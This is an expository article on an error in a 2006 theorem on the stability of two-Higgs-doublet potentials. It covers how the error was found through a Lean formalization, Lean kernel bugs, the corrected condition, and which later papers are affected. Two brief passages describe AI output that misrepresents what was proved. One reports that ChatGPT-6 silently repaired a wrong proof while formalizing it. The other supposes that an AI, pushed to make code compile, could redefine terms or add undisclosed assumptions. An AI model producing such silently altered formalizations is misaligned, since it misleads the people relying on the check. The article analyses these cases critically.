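Lean also accepts files that contain unproved statements. The keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and a user can declare any statement as an axiom. The command `#print axioms` detects both by listing everything a theorem assumes without proof. An ordinary Lean proof uses at most three standard axioms: that equivalent statements are equal, that related objects become equal in a quotient, and that one can choose an element from any nonempty type. Comparator, a tool that checks a possibly dishonest proof against a trusted statement, permits these three in the sample configuration shown on Reservoir, Lean's package index. Tooby-Smith's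 paper states his lemmas but replaces most of the proofs with dots, so running `#print axioms` on them requires building Physlib, which contains the full proofs.

Tooby-Smith wrote the definitions and statements largely without AI, but people misstate theorems too. The shortness of the code is probably a better safeguard against such mistakes. The definitions behind the final lemma take up fewer than a hundred lines, most of them formulas that a physicist can compare with the printed ones.

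### Bugs in Lean

Lean's reliability came into question a few months after the paper appeared. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it although it was wrong. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traced the failure to the kernel. In certain type definitions some parameters disappeared before the kernel had checked them, so the kernel could accept an expression of the wrong type. Such an expression could be used to prove `False`, from which any statement follows. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of `False` on 28 July, and the developers had a fix ready an hour after his report.

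The false proof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. The version in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which the proof exploited too. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who originally developed the proof assistant Isabelle, took this as evidence against relying on second checkers. He knew of no case where a second checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through. He also objected that systems like Lean, which store complete proof objects, put too much into the kernel.

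Two days later de Moura offered some counterevidence. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system to search for more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one he found. Because Selsam was deliberately looking for bugs, this does not fully answer Paulson, but it suggests that a second checker helps when it is up to date.

Lean's developers have since added more checkers. In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced a command that rechecks a project with the official kernel and, optionally, four others. One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. The official kernel checks that proof, and a fault in the compiler or in the software that runs the kernel could still cause errors. The month before, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) had shown that a bug outside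 the kernel, in a function that extracts substrings, made a nonsensical proof look as if it had been checked.

All of these are programming mistakes. Whether Lean's logic is sound is a separate question, and Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, offers some reassurance. He cites a 1997 result by Werner, who showed how to translate the usual axioms of set theory into the kind of type theory Lean uses. Werner also translated a version of that type theory back into set theory, with added axioms about very large sets. Mathematicians who trust set theory therefore have good reason to trust Lean's logic.

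The kernel bug gives little reason to doubt the result on the 2HDM. Tooby-Smith's code predates the repairs, but the bug that let the kernel accept the Collatz proof can be triggered only through metaprogramming, in which a program constructs a declaration and sends it straight to the kernel. In normal use, an earlier stage of Lean catches the faulty expression, so someone proving inequalities about doublets is unlikely to trigger the bug by accident. A reader can also check the counterexample without a computer, because it is an explicit formula.

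### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

Lean can also accept a correct proof of a statement that nobody intended. In November, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard proposed four questions to ask about a proof said to have passed Lean (Xena Project, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). The first is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. The others are whether the code compiles, whether it uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof.

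Buzzard illustrates the first question with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a statement, but it is false because 0 is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a website's audit of the 26 Lean files behind its own pages, using all four questions. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files prove.

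For some recent AI-written proofs, checking that the formal statement matches the intended theorem is a large task. According to the Xena Project post, the statement of the classification of finite simple groups in one AI-generated library depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones. In October, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Strictly speaking, Tooby-Smith's code also lacks the theorem in question, since it stops at condition C. But he says so in the paper, and he proves the statement his argument needs.

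Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, describe a subtler mismatch, in which the statement is right but the Lean proof differs from the written one. They gave ChatGPT-6 a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, with a wrong proof based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked it to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the resulting proof even though the written one was wrong.

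Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in the Lean version of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. For example, one lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean lemma needs five. They argue that the Lean code proves the theorem but doesn't show that the paper's argument is correct, and they take no position on whether it is.

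An unfaithful translation could easily have hidden the error in the 2006 text. Suppose someone had asked an AI system to translate Theorem 1 into Lean and to keep going until the code compiled. On Tooby-Smith's reading, the theorem is false, so no faithful version can compile without a `sorry` or an extra axiom. But the system could have made the code compile by defining "marginally stable" as condition C, which makes the claim true by definition, or by adding an undisclosed assumption that excludes the potentials for which the theorem fails. Koppens (2026), in *Autonomous formalisation of finite-dimensional quantum mechanics grounded in axiomatic foundations*, asks that a formal physics library capture the physical meaning of its source as well as the mathematics. In this case, the physical meaning is a lower bound on the energy.

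One way to check a translation into Lean is to translate it back into ordinary language. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) does this with a translator that sees only the Lean code and an AI judge that decides whether the result implies the original statement. The same test is easy to do by hand on Tooby-Smith's final lemma. In ordinary language, the lemma is that for some choice of parameters, the potential has no lower bound, although J₄ is never negative and J₂ is never negative where J₄ is zero. This contradicts the claim that condition C is sufficient for a lower bound.

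## Correcting the theorem

Condition C lets each ray have its own lower bound. To repair the theorem, the condition must instead require a single number that lies below the lowest value of V on every ray. Tooby-Smith proved in Lean that this corrected condition is equivalent to stability, and Maniatis and colleagues now include it in their corrected text.

### The missing constant

Completing the square in K₀, as for a single doublet, gives the lowest value of V on a ray with negative J₂ and positive J₄. It is −J₂²/(4J₄), at K₀ = −J₂/(2J₄). A potential is therefore stable exactly when two things hold:

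- J₄(k) ≥ 0 for every k in the ball.
- There is a constant c ≥ 0 such that J₂(k)² ≤ 4c·J₄(k) for every k in the ball with J₂(k) < 0.

The inequality avoids dividing by J₄, so it also applies where J₄ is zero. There it becomes J₂² ≤ 0, which rules out a negative J₂. The new condition therefore includes condition C and adds only that the same c must work for every direction.

To see that −c is a lower bound for V, take a direction with J₂ < 0. Then c must be positive, and

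4c(V + c) = 4c² + 4cK₀J₂ + 4cK₀²J₄ ≥ 4c² + 4cK₀J₂ + K₀²J₂² = (2c + K₀J₂)² ≥ 0.

Dividing by 4c gives V ≥ −c. In the remaining directions V ≥ 0, and V = 0 when both doublets vanish.

Conversely, suppose that V ≥ −c for all field values. Then J₄ cannot be negative anywhere. On every ray with negative J₂, the potential reaches −J₂²/(4J₄), so c must be at least J₂²/(4J₄) there. The smallest c that works is therefore the depth of the potential below its value V = 0 at vanishing fields.

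The corrected text gives the condition as equation 4.9, with a constant C, which agrees with Tooby-Smith's version if C = 4c. Where J₂ is negative, J₄ must be positive, so dividing Tooby-Smith's inequality by J₄ gives J₂²/J₄ ≤ 4c. A number C that bounds this ratio in all such directions exists exactly when c does, and the lower bound on V is then −C/4.

### Why strong and weak potentials need no extra check

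The corrected text also adds proofs that strong and weak potentials are bounded from below, where the 2006 text had considered each ray separately.

The proofs rely on the ball of directions being compact, which for a set of points in space means closed and bounded. A continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum somewhere in the set. The relevant function is J₂²/(4J₄), the depth of V along a ray with negative J₂.

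For strong and weak potentials, J₄ is positive throughout the closed set of directions with J₂ ≤ 0, so the depth has a maximum there, which can serve as c. If the set is empty, V is never negative and c = 0 works. For example, if V₄ = ‖Φ₁‖⁴ + ‖Φ₂‖⁴, then J₄ ≥ ½ and J₂ ≥ ξ₀ − |ξ|, so V ≥ −(|ξ| − ξ₀)²/2 when |ξ| > ξ₀.

In the marginal case, J₄ is zero in at least one of these directions, so the depth is undefined there. Removing every direction where this happens leaves a set that is no longer closed. A continuous function on such a set can stay bounded or grow without limit, as 1/x does for x between 0 and 1, so compactness does not determine whether the depth is bounded.

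### Marginal potentials with and without a bound

The potential V = K₁ + K₁² has J₂ = k₁ and J₄ = k₁². Both are zero on the disc k₁ = 0, so the potential is marginal. Everywhere else J₂²/J₄ = 1, so c = ¼ satisfies the condition and V ≥ −¼. Completing the square gives V = (K₁ + ½)² − ¼, which confirms the bound and shows that V reaches it when K₁ = −½.

Tooby-Smith's counterexample has J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². On the surface of the ball with k₃ = 0, k₂² equals 1 − k₁², and

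J₂²/J₄ = (1 − k₁²)/(1 − k₁)² = (1 + k₁)/(1 − k₁).

As k₁ approaches 1 along the half of this circle where k₂ is negative, the ratio eventually exceeds any constant, so no c works and the potential has no lower bound.

One can watch the bound disappear in a family of potentials that ends at the counterexample. For a number a between 0 and 1, let

J₄ = (k₁ − a)², J₂ = √(1 − a²) + k₂.

J₄ is zero where k₁ = a. On that slice of the ball, k₂ is at least −√(1 − a²), so J₂ is nonnegative and reaches zero at one point on the surface. Every member of the family is therefore marginal. Setting a = 1 gives the formulas of the counterexample.

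To make J₂ negative, one has to move off the slice to k₁ = a − r for some positive r. The ball then allows k₂ to go down to −√(1 − (a − r)²). When a is below 1, this makes J₂ no lower than −ar/√(1 − a²), while J₄ is r². The ratio J₂²/J₄ is therefore at most a²/(1 − a²), and

V ≥ −a²/(4(1 − a²)).

This bound is about −1.07 for a = 0.9, −12.3 for a = 0.99 and −125 for a = 0.999, but there is no bound at a = 1. The 2006 theorem classifies all four potentials as marginally stable, which is wrong only for a = 1.

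The members with a between 0 and 1 also have a less obvious defect. The bound above is the best possible, but V never equals it. V only approaches it as r shrinks to zero, and the field size at which V is lowest on each ray, K₀ = −J₂/(2J₄), grows without limit at the same time. These potentials are stable and still have no state of lowest energy, so they have no vacuum. Strong and weak potentials always have one, because the depth reaches its largest value in some direction and at a finite K₀. (If J₂ is never negative, the lowest state is the one with vanishing fields.)

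In the corrected text, Maniatis and colleagues open their section on finding the minimum by restricting it to strong and weak potentials. This restriction makes sense because, even with the right condition for a lower bound, a method that looks for the vacuum among the stationary points of V could fail on a marginal potential.

### What Theorem 1 now decides

The correction doesn't change the strong, weak and unstable verdicts, which were already correct. A potential without a quartic part needs no new check, because V is then K₀·J₂, which is never negative when ξ₀ = |ξ|.

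For other potentials, the marginal verdict now establishes only condition C. To determine whether the potential has a lower bound, one must also check whether some constant C satisfies equation 4.9. The corrected text still describes the theorem as "a complete characterisation of the stability properties" of the general potential. This is an overstatement, because the procedure does not determine whether the potentials that caused the problem are stable.

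The extra check can be short. The MSSM potential is marginal when ξ₀ = √(ξ₁² + ξ₂²). Then ξ₀ + ξ₁k₁ + ξ₂k₂ is never negative in the ball, so J₂ ≥ ξ₃k₃. Wherever J₂ is negative, J₂² is then at most ξ₃²k₃². Meanwhile 1 − k₁² − k₂² is at least k₃², so the formula for J₄ gives J₄ ≥ (g² + g′²)k₃²/8. Together these yield

J₂² ≤ 8ξ₃²/(g² + g′²) · J₄,

and V ≥ −2ξ₃²/(g² + g′²). The marginal MSSM potential is stable after all. But if ξ₀ and ξ₃ are both nonzero, V approaches this bound without reaching it, so a model that needs a vacuum still has to satisfy the strict inequality that Maniatis and colleagues gave in 2006.

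### Can the constant be removed?

The correct condition is harder to use than condition C, because one has to search for c. Tooby-Smith notes that it keeps the ∃ for c from the definition of stability, but its ∀ covers only three real numbers. He believes it is an open question whether one can simplify the condition further, and he invites anyone who tries this to contribute the result to Physlib.

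In principle, the constant can be eliminated. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that any statement built from polynomial equations and inequalities, with ∃ and ∀ ranging over the real numbers, is equivalent to one without quantifiers. Stability is such a statement about the 14 parameters of V, so some finite combination of polynomial equations and inequalities in those parameters holds exactly when V has a lower bound. However, the running time of the standard algorithms for finding it can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables. Their output can also be far too long to read, so the practical question is whether a usable condition exists.

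It does, and it needs only quantities already in the recipe. The following argument is not in Tooby-Smith's paper and Lean has not checked it, but it is short enough to follow by hand.

Suppose the recipe gives the marginal verdict. By Giraldo and Burbano's formula, stationary points with different multipliers have different values of J₄, so f is zero at only one u in I. Let p be a direction in which J₄ and J₂ are both zero. On axes that make the matrix η_ab diagonal,

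J₄(k) = Σ (μ_a − u)(k_a − p_a)² − u(1 − |k|²)

J₂(k) = Σ ξ_a(k_a − p_a).

Here u cannot be positive, because J₄ would then be negative just inside the surface. No μ_a can be smaller than u either, because J₄ would then be negative elsewhere on the surface, or near p if p lies inside the ball. Both parts of J₄ are therefore nonnegative.

Trouble can come only from components with μ_a = u, since J₂ may depend on them while the sum in J₄ does not. The recipe already has a name for the part of (ξ₁, ξ₂, ξ₃) along these components, ξ⊥. If ξ⊥ is zero, or if u is not an eigenvalue at all, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

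J₂² ≤ J₄ · Σ ξ_a²/(μ_a − u),

where the sum runs over the components with μ_a > u. A quarter of the sum serves as c, and the potential is stable. For V = K₁ + K₁² this gives c = ¼ again.

If ξ⊥ is not zero, the outcome depends on f′(u). Let r be the distance between k and p in the components with μ_a > u. The other components of k have a squared length of at most f′(u) + 2r, because k lies in the ball. The same components of p have a squared length of f′(u) and point opposite to ξ⊥, which minimizes J₂ over the directions where J₄ is zero.

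When f′(u) is positive, the square root of f′(u) + 2r exceeds that of f′(u) by at most r/√f′(u). J₂ can therefore fall below zero by no more than a constant times r. J₄ is at least a positive constant times r², so the ratio J₂²/J₄ is bounded wherever J₂ is negative, and the potential is stable. (If every μ_a equals u, r is always zero and J₂ is never negative.)

This estimate fails when f′(u) is zero. If we move from p along the surface by a small angle θ, opposite to ξ⊥, J₂ is approximately −|ξ⊥|θ, while J₄ shrinks like θ⁴. The ratio then grows like 1/θ², so V has no lower bound.

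A marginal potential is unstable exactly when f′(u) = 0 and ξ⊥ ≠ 0 at the value of u where f(u) = 0. In the family that ends at the counterexample, u is 0, ξ⊥ is (0, 1, 0) and f′(0) is 1 − a², which is zero only at a = 1. For the MSSM, f′ is 1 everywhere, so the marginal potential is stable. Someone using the recipe has already computed u, ξ⊥ and f′(u) when they find that a potential is marginal, so they can decide whether it is stable without searching for c.

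The test also shows that the theorem fails only when one of the eigenvalues μ_a equals u, the corresponding η_a vanishes, and f(u) and f′(u) are both zero. A small change in the quartic parameters will usually break at least one of these equalities. Nobody could establish from measured or rounded parameters that f′(u) is exactly zero. The family above suggests that nearby potentials have a lower bound, but possibly a very low one.

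### How the correction was published

Tooby-Smith posted his preprint on 9 March 2026 and revised it in April. He thanks, among others, Krippendorf, the Lean and Physlib communities, and Ali Uncu and other members of a group at Bath that works on the mathematical foundations of computation.

The European Physical Journal C, which had published the 2006 paper, received a *Correction* (2026) on 16 April, 38 days after the preprint appeared. It accepted the *Correction* on 15 June and published it online on 6 July, just under four months after the error became public. The *Correction* is a separate, open-access document that links to the original article.

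Maniatis and colleagues also revised the full text of their preprint, apparently on 28 July, nearly twenty years after the August 2006 version. The corrected text contains equation 4.9 and the footnote thanking Tooby-Smith. The additions shift the later equation numbers in the section on stability. The weak condition, for example, was equation 4.5 in 2006 and is now 4.7, so citations by equation number need to specify the version.

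## Finding out which later results depend on the error

The error can affect a result based on the 2006 theorem only if that result uses the marginal verdict as proof of a lower bound. The strong, weak and unstable verdicts are correct, so checking a paper means finding out which verdict it relies on. The first paper to check is the 2006 paper itself, which applies the theorem to two models and then develops a method for finding the vacuum.

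### The two models in the 2006 paper

The first model comes from Gunion and co-authors. With x₁ and x₂ for the squared lengths of the doublets and z for Φ₁†Φ₂, its quartic part is

V₄ = λ₁x₁² + λ₂x₂² + λ₃(x₁ + x₂)² + λ₄(x₁x₂ − |z|²) + λ₅(Re z)² + λ₆(Im z)² + λ₇(Re z)(Im z).

(These λ are not the traditional ones used elsewhere.) Maniatis and colleagues ask only when this potential is stable in the strong sense. Their answer is that λ₁ + λ₃ and λ₂ + λ₃ must be positive, and that λ₄ and κ must both exceed

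−2λ₃ − 2√((λ₁ + λ₃)(λ₂ + λ₃)),

where κ = ½(λ₅ + λ₆ − √((λ₅ − λ₆)² + λ₇²)).

One can confirm this without Theorem 1. For fixed lengths, |z|² can take any value from 0 to x₁x₂. The last four terms are lowest at one end of that range, where they equal λ₄x₁x₂ or κx₁x₂. If m is the smaller of λ₄ and κ, the lowest value of V₄ is therefore

(λ₁ + λ₃)x₁² + (λ₂ + λ₃)x₂² + (2λ₃ + m)x₁x₂,

and this is positive for all lengths, unless both are zero, exactly under the conditions above. The numerical study of the same model later in the paper is also safe. It sets λ₃ = 0.1, λ₄ = 0.2, λ₅ = λ₆ = 0.4 and λ₇ = 0 and varies λ₁ = λ₂, so the conditions reduce to λ₁ > −0.1, and Maniatis and colleagues made sure that their values satisfied them.

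The 2006 text also gives a simpler set of sufficient conditions, which has a small flaw unrelated to the marginal case. The conditions are that λ₁ to λ₄ are positive and 4λ₅λ₆ > λ₇², but λ₅ has to be positive too. If λ₁ to λ₄ are 1, λ₅ = λ₆ = −7 and λ₇ = 0, the printed inequalities hold, but V₄ = −x₁² when the two doublets are equal.

The second model is the MSSM, where J₂ has to be positive on the equator of the ball because J₄ is zero there. In the model's usual parameters, the lowest value of J₂ on the equator is ξ₀ − |m₃²|, with

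ξ₀ = |μ|² + ½(m₁² + m₂²).

Here μ is a mass parameter that supersymmetry allows, while m₁², m₂² and m₃² come from supersymmetry breaking. The strict inequality |m₃²| < ξ₀ puts the model in the weak case, where the theorem is correct.

For a standard benchmark called SPS1a, Maniatis and colleagues give |μ|² + m₁² = 157,486, |μ|² + m₂² = −2,541 and |m₃²| = 15,341, all in GeV². This makes ξ₀ about 77,470, five times what the inequality requires.

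The mass of the Z boson also keeps the model away from the border. Combining the 2006 formulas for the vacuum and for m_Z gives

m_Z² = 2ξ₀(|ξ₃|/s − 1), with s = √(ξ₀² − |m₃²|²).

The benchmark values give a Z mass of 91.2 GeV, as they should. If |m₃²| approaches ξ₀ while ξ₀ and ξ₃ stay fixed and nonzero, s goes to zero and the predicted Z mass grows without limit. The vacuum moves to infinite field values, so the marginal MSSM has a lower bound but no vacuum.

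### Symmetry breaking and the global minimum

The 2006 paper's results on the vacuum need the strong or weak case. Multiplying both squared lengths by t turns V into tV₂ + t²V₄. At a stationary point, the derivative with respect to t is zero at t = 1, so V₂ = −2V₄ and V = −V₄. In the strong and weak cases, V₄ is never negative, and V₂ and V₄ are both zero only when the fields are zero. V is therefore negative at every stationary point with nonzero fields.

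Maniatis and colleagues use this to rank the stationary points. The relevant ones lie on the surface K₀² = K₁² + K₂² + K₃², where electromagnetism is unbroken and the photon is massless. Each has a Lagrange multiplier, and the point with the largest multiplier has the lowest V. If that multiplier is positive, the point is the global minimum, and the multiplier determines the mass of the charged Higgs boson.

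The 2006 text states the weak condition as an assumption in the derivation that V is negative. The derivation fails without this assumption. For example, for the marginal potential V = ‖Φ₁‖⁴, every pair of doublets with Φ₁ = 0 is a stationary point with V = 0, however large Φ₂ is. The text refers to the condition again in the discussion of when the vacuum has nonzero fields.

Tooby-Smith does not go through these results, but he does not believe the error affects them "in any major way". The assumption in the 2006 derivation supports this view.

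### A two-doublet model with a vacuum is safe

What would happen if someone applied the method to a potential for which the theorem is wrong? In terms of the doublets, Tooby-Smith's counterexample is

V = 2 Im(Φ₁†Φ₂) + ‖Φ₁ − Φ₂‖⁴.

A change of basis puts it in a simpler form,

V = 4‖Φ₁‖⁴ − 2 Re(Φ₁†Φ₂).

If Φ₁ stays at (1, 0) while Φ₂ = (R, 0) grows, V = 4 − 2R, which has no lower bound. Along any single ray, Φ₁ would have to grow too, and the quartic term would eventually dominate.

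The only stationary point of this potential is where both fields are zero. V is linear in Φ₂, so its derivative with respect to Φ₂ is zero only if Φ₁ = 0, and the derivative with respect to Φ₁ is then zero only if Φ₂ = 0. Someone using the 2006 method to look for a vacuum would therefore find no candidate with nonzero fields.

The same is true of every two-doublet potential that the theorem wrongly calls marginally stable. The argument is not in either paper and Lean has not checked it. It uses the test for marginal potentials from the previous section, by which V has no lower bound exactly when f′(u) = 0 and ξ⊥ ≠ 0. Write Q for (K₁, K₂, K₃) and p for the direction in which J₄ and J₂ are both zero. Then

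V = Σ ξ_a(Q_a − p_aK₀) + Σ (μ_a − u)(Q_a − p_aK₀)² − u(K₀² − |Q|²).

At a stationary point with nonzero fields, the derivatives of V − v(K₀² − |Q|²) vanish for some multiplier v, with v = 0 if K₀ > |Q|. Moving (K₀, Q) in the direction (1, p) leaves every Q_a − p_aK₀ unchanged, so the derivative in this direction is −2(u + v)(K₀ − p·Q). Since p has length 1, this vanishes only if v = −u or Q = K₀p.

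If Q moves along ξ⊥ instead, the squares do not contribute to the derivative, because μ_a = u for those components. The terms with u and v do not contribute either, because u + v = 0 or Q = K₀p, and p has no component along ξ⊥ when f′(u) = 0. The derivative is |ξ⊥|, which is not zero, so no such stationary point exists.

Physicists who study a 2HDM usually want a vacuum with a field value of 246 GeV, and many start from that vacuum and the Higgs masses and work back to the couplings. Their potential then has a stationary point with nonzero fields by construction. If such a potential meets the theorem's condition for marginal stability, it has a lower bound. They still have to compare the value of V at the vacuum with its values elsewhere, because a marginal potential can have a lower bound that it never reaches.

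### Models with three or more doublets

The 2014 three-doublet paper repeats the false claim in equation 4.6, and Maniatis and Nachtmann repeat it for n doublets in equation 4.8. Both papers give the same justification as the 2006 paper.

The examples in the three-doublet paper do not depend on the claim. With x₃ for the squared length of the third doublet, the first is

V = −μ²x₃ + λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)²

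with λ positive, which is strong because J₄ is the same positive number in every direction. The second is

V = m₁²x₁ + m₂²x₂ − μ²x₃ + λx₃²

with all four parameters m₁², m₂², μ² and λ positive. Its quartic part vanishes when Φ₃ = 0, but V₂ is then positive unless the other doublets vanish as well, so the potential is weak. In both examples V ≥ −μ⁴/(4λ). The n-doublet paper refers back to the two earlier papers for explicit examples.

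The general claim is false for any number of doublets above one, since a potential can contain the two-doublet counterexample. With three doublets the consequences can be worse, because the failure need not show up in a search for the vacuum. Consider

V = 4‖Φ₁‖⁴ − 2 Re(Φ₁†Φ₂) − ‖Φ₃‖² + ‖Φ₃‖⁴ + 4‖Φ₃‖²(‖Φ₁‖² + ‖Φ₂‖²).

This example is not in the literature discussed here, but one can check it by hand. The quartic part is never negative, and it is zero only when Φ₁ = Φ₃ = 0, where V₂ is zero too. Condition C therefore holds and the potential is marginal. Setting Φ₃ = 0 recovers the two-doublet counterexample, so V has no lower bound.

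Yet the vacuum at Φ₁ = Φ₂ = 0 and ‖Φ₃‖² = ½, where V = −¼, looks acceptable. For small Φ₁ and Φ₂, the potential there rises by at least ‖Φ₁‖² + ‖Φ₂‖², because 2 Re(Φ₁†Φ₂) is at most that sum. All the physical Higgs bosons have positive squared masses, and the photon stays massless. The other stationary points have V = 0 and V ≈ −0.17.

According to the three-doublet paper, if a potential is stable, its stationary point with the lowest V is the global minimum. Someone who trusted condition C would therefore conclude that the state with V = −¼ is the true vacuum, although other field values give arbitrarily low energy.

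The papers on three and n doublets also conclude that the global minimum is among the stationary points solely because the potential has a lower bound. But a potential can have a lower bound and no minimum, as in the marginal MSSM. The 2006 text assumed the weak condition at the corresponding step, and the later papers omit this assumption. They would need the corrected condition to establish a lower bound, and a separate restriction to strong and weak potentials when looking for the vacuum.

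The corrected condition carries over unchanged, because completing the square in K₀ works for any set of directions. The allowed directions still form a closed and bounded set, so strong and weak potentials remain safe. The test that uses f′(u) and ξ⊥ does not carry over, because it requires the directions to fill a ball.

The *Correction* covers only the 2006 article. The second arXiv version of the paper by Maniatis and Nachtmann still has the uncorrected condition.

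### Other work that uses the theorem

Giraldo and Burbano's shortcut for finding the smallest value of J₄ and their conditions for strong stability do not depend on the error. Their work depends on it only where they treat the check on J₂ as a guarantee of marginal stability. The error does not affect the 2010 paper on models with N doublets, because that paper has no marginal grade of stability.

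Tooby-Smith points out that many authors discuss stability using only the quartic terms, without considering J₂, and that the error does not invalidate their conclusions. Those who require J₄ > 0 in every direction are working in the strong case.

It matters that the inequality is strict. A paper that asked only for J₄ ≥ 0 would accept the counterexample, and it would also accept potentials that violate condition C, such as

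V = ½(x₁ − x₂)² − x₁ − x₂,

which falls without limit along x₁ = x₂. That mistake would be independent of the 2006 theorem, which checks J₂ for exactly this reason.

Some research deliberately studies the border case. The multiple point principle is the hypothesis that the parameters of nature take values for which several vacua have the same energy. In a common version, one of these vacua lies at enormous field values, where V₂ is negligible and V₄ must nearly vanish. A classical potential with J₄ = 0 in some direction is outside the strong case. Quantum corrections also matter at such large field values, because they make the couplings depend on the energy scale. Whether such a study is affected depends on whether it infers a lower bound from condition C when J₂ is also zero or gets the bound in some other way.

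### How special the failing potentials are

The theorem fails only if several parameters satisfy exact equalities. The most common form of the 2HDM has a symmetry under Φ₁ → −Φ₁, which suppresses unwanted transitions between quark types and sets the traditional couplings λ₆ and λ₇ to zero. If the quadratic terms break this symmetry, physicists call it softly broken, and the parameter m₁₂² can be nonzero.

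For such a model, the test from the previous section reduces to conditions on the traditional parameters. Up to swapping the doublets, the theorem can fail only if

λ₂ = 0, λ₃ + λ₄ = |λ₅| and m₂₂² = 0,

with λ₁ positive and m₁₂² nonzero. Under these conditions Φ₂ can grow at no cost in energy. Adding a small, fixed Φ₁ with the right phase costs only a fixed amount, while the term with m₁₂² lowers V in proportion to the length of Φ₂. (If λ₅ is nonzero, m₁₂² must also have a nonzero part with the matching phase.)

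A scan that draws the parameters at random from continuous ranges has zero probability of satisfying three exact equalities. The theorem is correct for points that only come close to satisfying them. For example, adding a small term δ‖Φ₂‖⁴ to 4‖Φ₁‖⁴ − 2 Re(Φ₁†Φ₂) makes the potential stable in the strong sense, with a minimum of −1/(4√δ), which is −25 for δ = 0.0001.

Scans on a grid and examples with round numbers are less safe, because people often set couplings to zero or make them equal. The counterexample uses only the values 0, 2, −2 and i in its original basis.

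In models with two doublets, symmetry often prevents the theorem from failing, though symmetric models are a natural place to look for failures because symmetries can also enforce equalities. If a symmetry requires λ₁ = λ₂ and λ₇ = −λ₆, as in the MSSM, then η₁, η₂ and η₃ are zero, f′(u) is 1 for every u, and the theorem holds. If the symmetry under Φ₁ → −Φ₁ is exact, m₁₂² is zero and the failure described above cannot occur.

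The remaining models are those in which a symmetry imposes the equalities on the quartic terms but the quadratic terms break that symmetry. Even these have no stationary point with nonzero fields when the theorem fails, so they could not describe the observed masses of the W and Z bosons at the classical level. With three or more doublets, the absence of such a stationary point is not guaranteed, so symmetries that force J₄ to zero in some direction deserve a closer look.

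### How far anyone has checked

Tooby-Smith does not expect the error to have a large impact on later results, because many authors use only the quartic terms and the affected potentials lie on the boundary between stable and unstable. Maniatis and colleagues changed only this marginal case in their corrected text.

He bases his estimate on where the error lies. He calls the 2006 paper "widely cited" but gives no citation count, and he does not report having gone through the papers that cite it. For two doublets, the absence of stationary points makes his estimate more secure, at least for models with a vacuum like the observed one. It gives no such assurance for three or more doublets, so someone would have to check whether each paper that relies on condition C uses a potential with J₄ and J₂ both zero in some direction.

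## Why referees and readers missed the error for twenty years

No referee reports on the 2006 paper are known to be public, and nobody involved is known to have explained how the error got through. Tooby-Smith does not discuss why it lasted. He thanks the four physicists who wrote the 2006 paper, and Igor Ivanov, who worked on the same potential at the same time, for discussions, but the only point he reports from those discussions is that rays alone are not always enough. Any explanation therefore has to rest on the 2006 text and on what other physicists did with the same problem.

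### Half a sentence in a long paper

The 2006 paper has nine sections, two appendices and five numbered theorems, and Maniatis and colleagues prove much of it carefully. For example, they work through three cases in an appendix to show that two pairs of doublets with the same K differ only by a symmetry transformation. But they spend only half a sentence on the claim that condition C is sufficient for stability. Just before it, they write that the behaviour of V as K₀ → ∞ determines stability, and "hence" that the signs of J₄ and J₂ do. A reader who accepts this step has accepted the error, because the only step left is to apply the one-doublet rule.

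Several columns of algebra follow, on stationary points, Lagrange multipliers and exceptional solutions. A referee looking for mistakes would probably have checked this algebra, which is correct.

The 2006 paper also contains the tool that exposes the gap. A few lines after condition C, Maniatis and colleagues use the compactness of the ball of directions to show that J₄ reaches its minimum. They use compactness again in their corrected text to settle the strong and weak cases. In his abstract, Tooby-Smith credits the 2006 paper with "the best methods and techniques available at the time". That is generous, since compactness and completing the square were not new in 2006.

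The brevity of the claim explains why someone reading quickly would miss the error, but it is a less convincing explanation for people who worked on the theorem itself. Maniatis and Nachtmann restated condition C for n doublets in 2015, and Giraldo and Burbano reworked the part about stationary points in 2018. They looked closely at what follows from condition C, but none of them re-examined the step that leads to it.

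### Why the claim looks right

The counterexample's quartic part is never negative, and its quadratic part is zero wherever the quartic part is zero. Tooby-Smith believes that many readers "would naively think" such a potential is stable.

Arguments that treat each ray separately had also given correct results elsewhere. Ivanov's *Minkowski space structure of the Higgs potential in 2HDM*, posted in September 2006, uses one to show that the potential has no maximum except possibly at zero fields. Along each ray V = Mr² + λr⁴, where r is the size of the fields and λ is assumed to be positive. A stationary point with r > 0 is then a minimum along its own ray, so it cannot be a maximum of V. This is valid because a single direction in which V rises is enough to rule out a maximum. A ray-by-ray argument for a lower bound looks much the same on paper, but a lower bound requires comparing all the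 rays with each other.

Physicists commonly describe stability in terms of directions too. *2HDMC* (2009), the manual for a program of the same name that calculates the properties of two-doublet models, requires the potential to be positive "in all field space directions for asymptotically large values of the fields". *Theoretical constraints on beyond Standard Model extensions of the Higgs potential* (2026), which appeared eight months after the error became public, still describes the usual method as checking positivity when the fields tend to infinity. This wording is harmless as long as J₄ is positive in every direction, so people who only worked in this strong case had no reason to distrust it.

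### Checks that could not catch it

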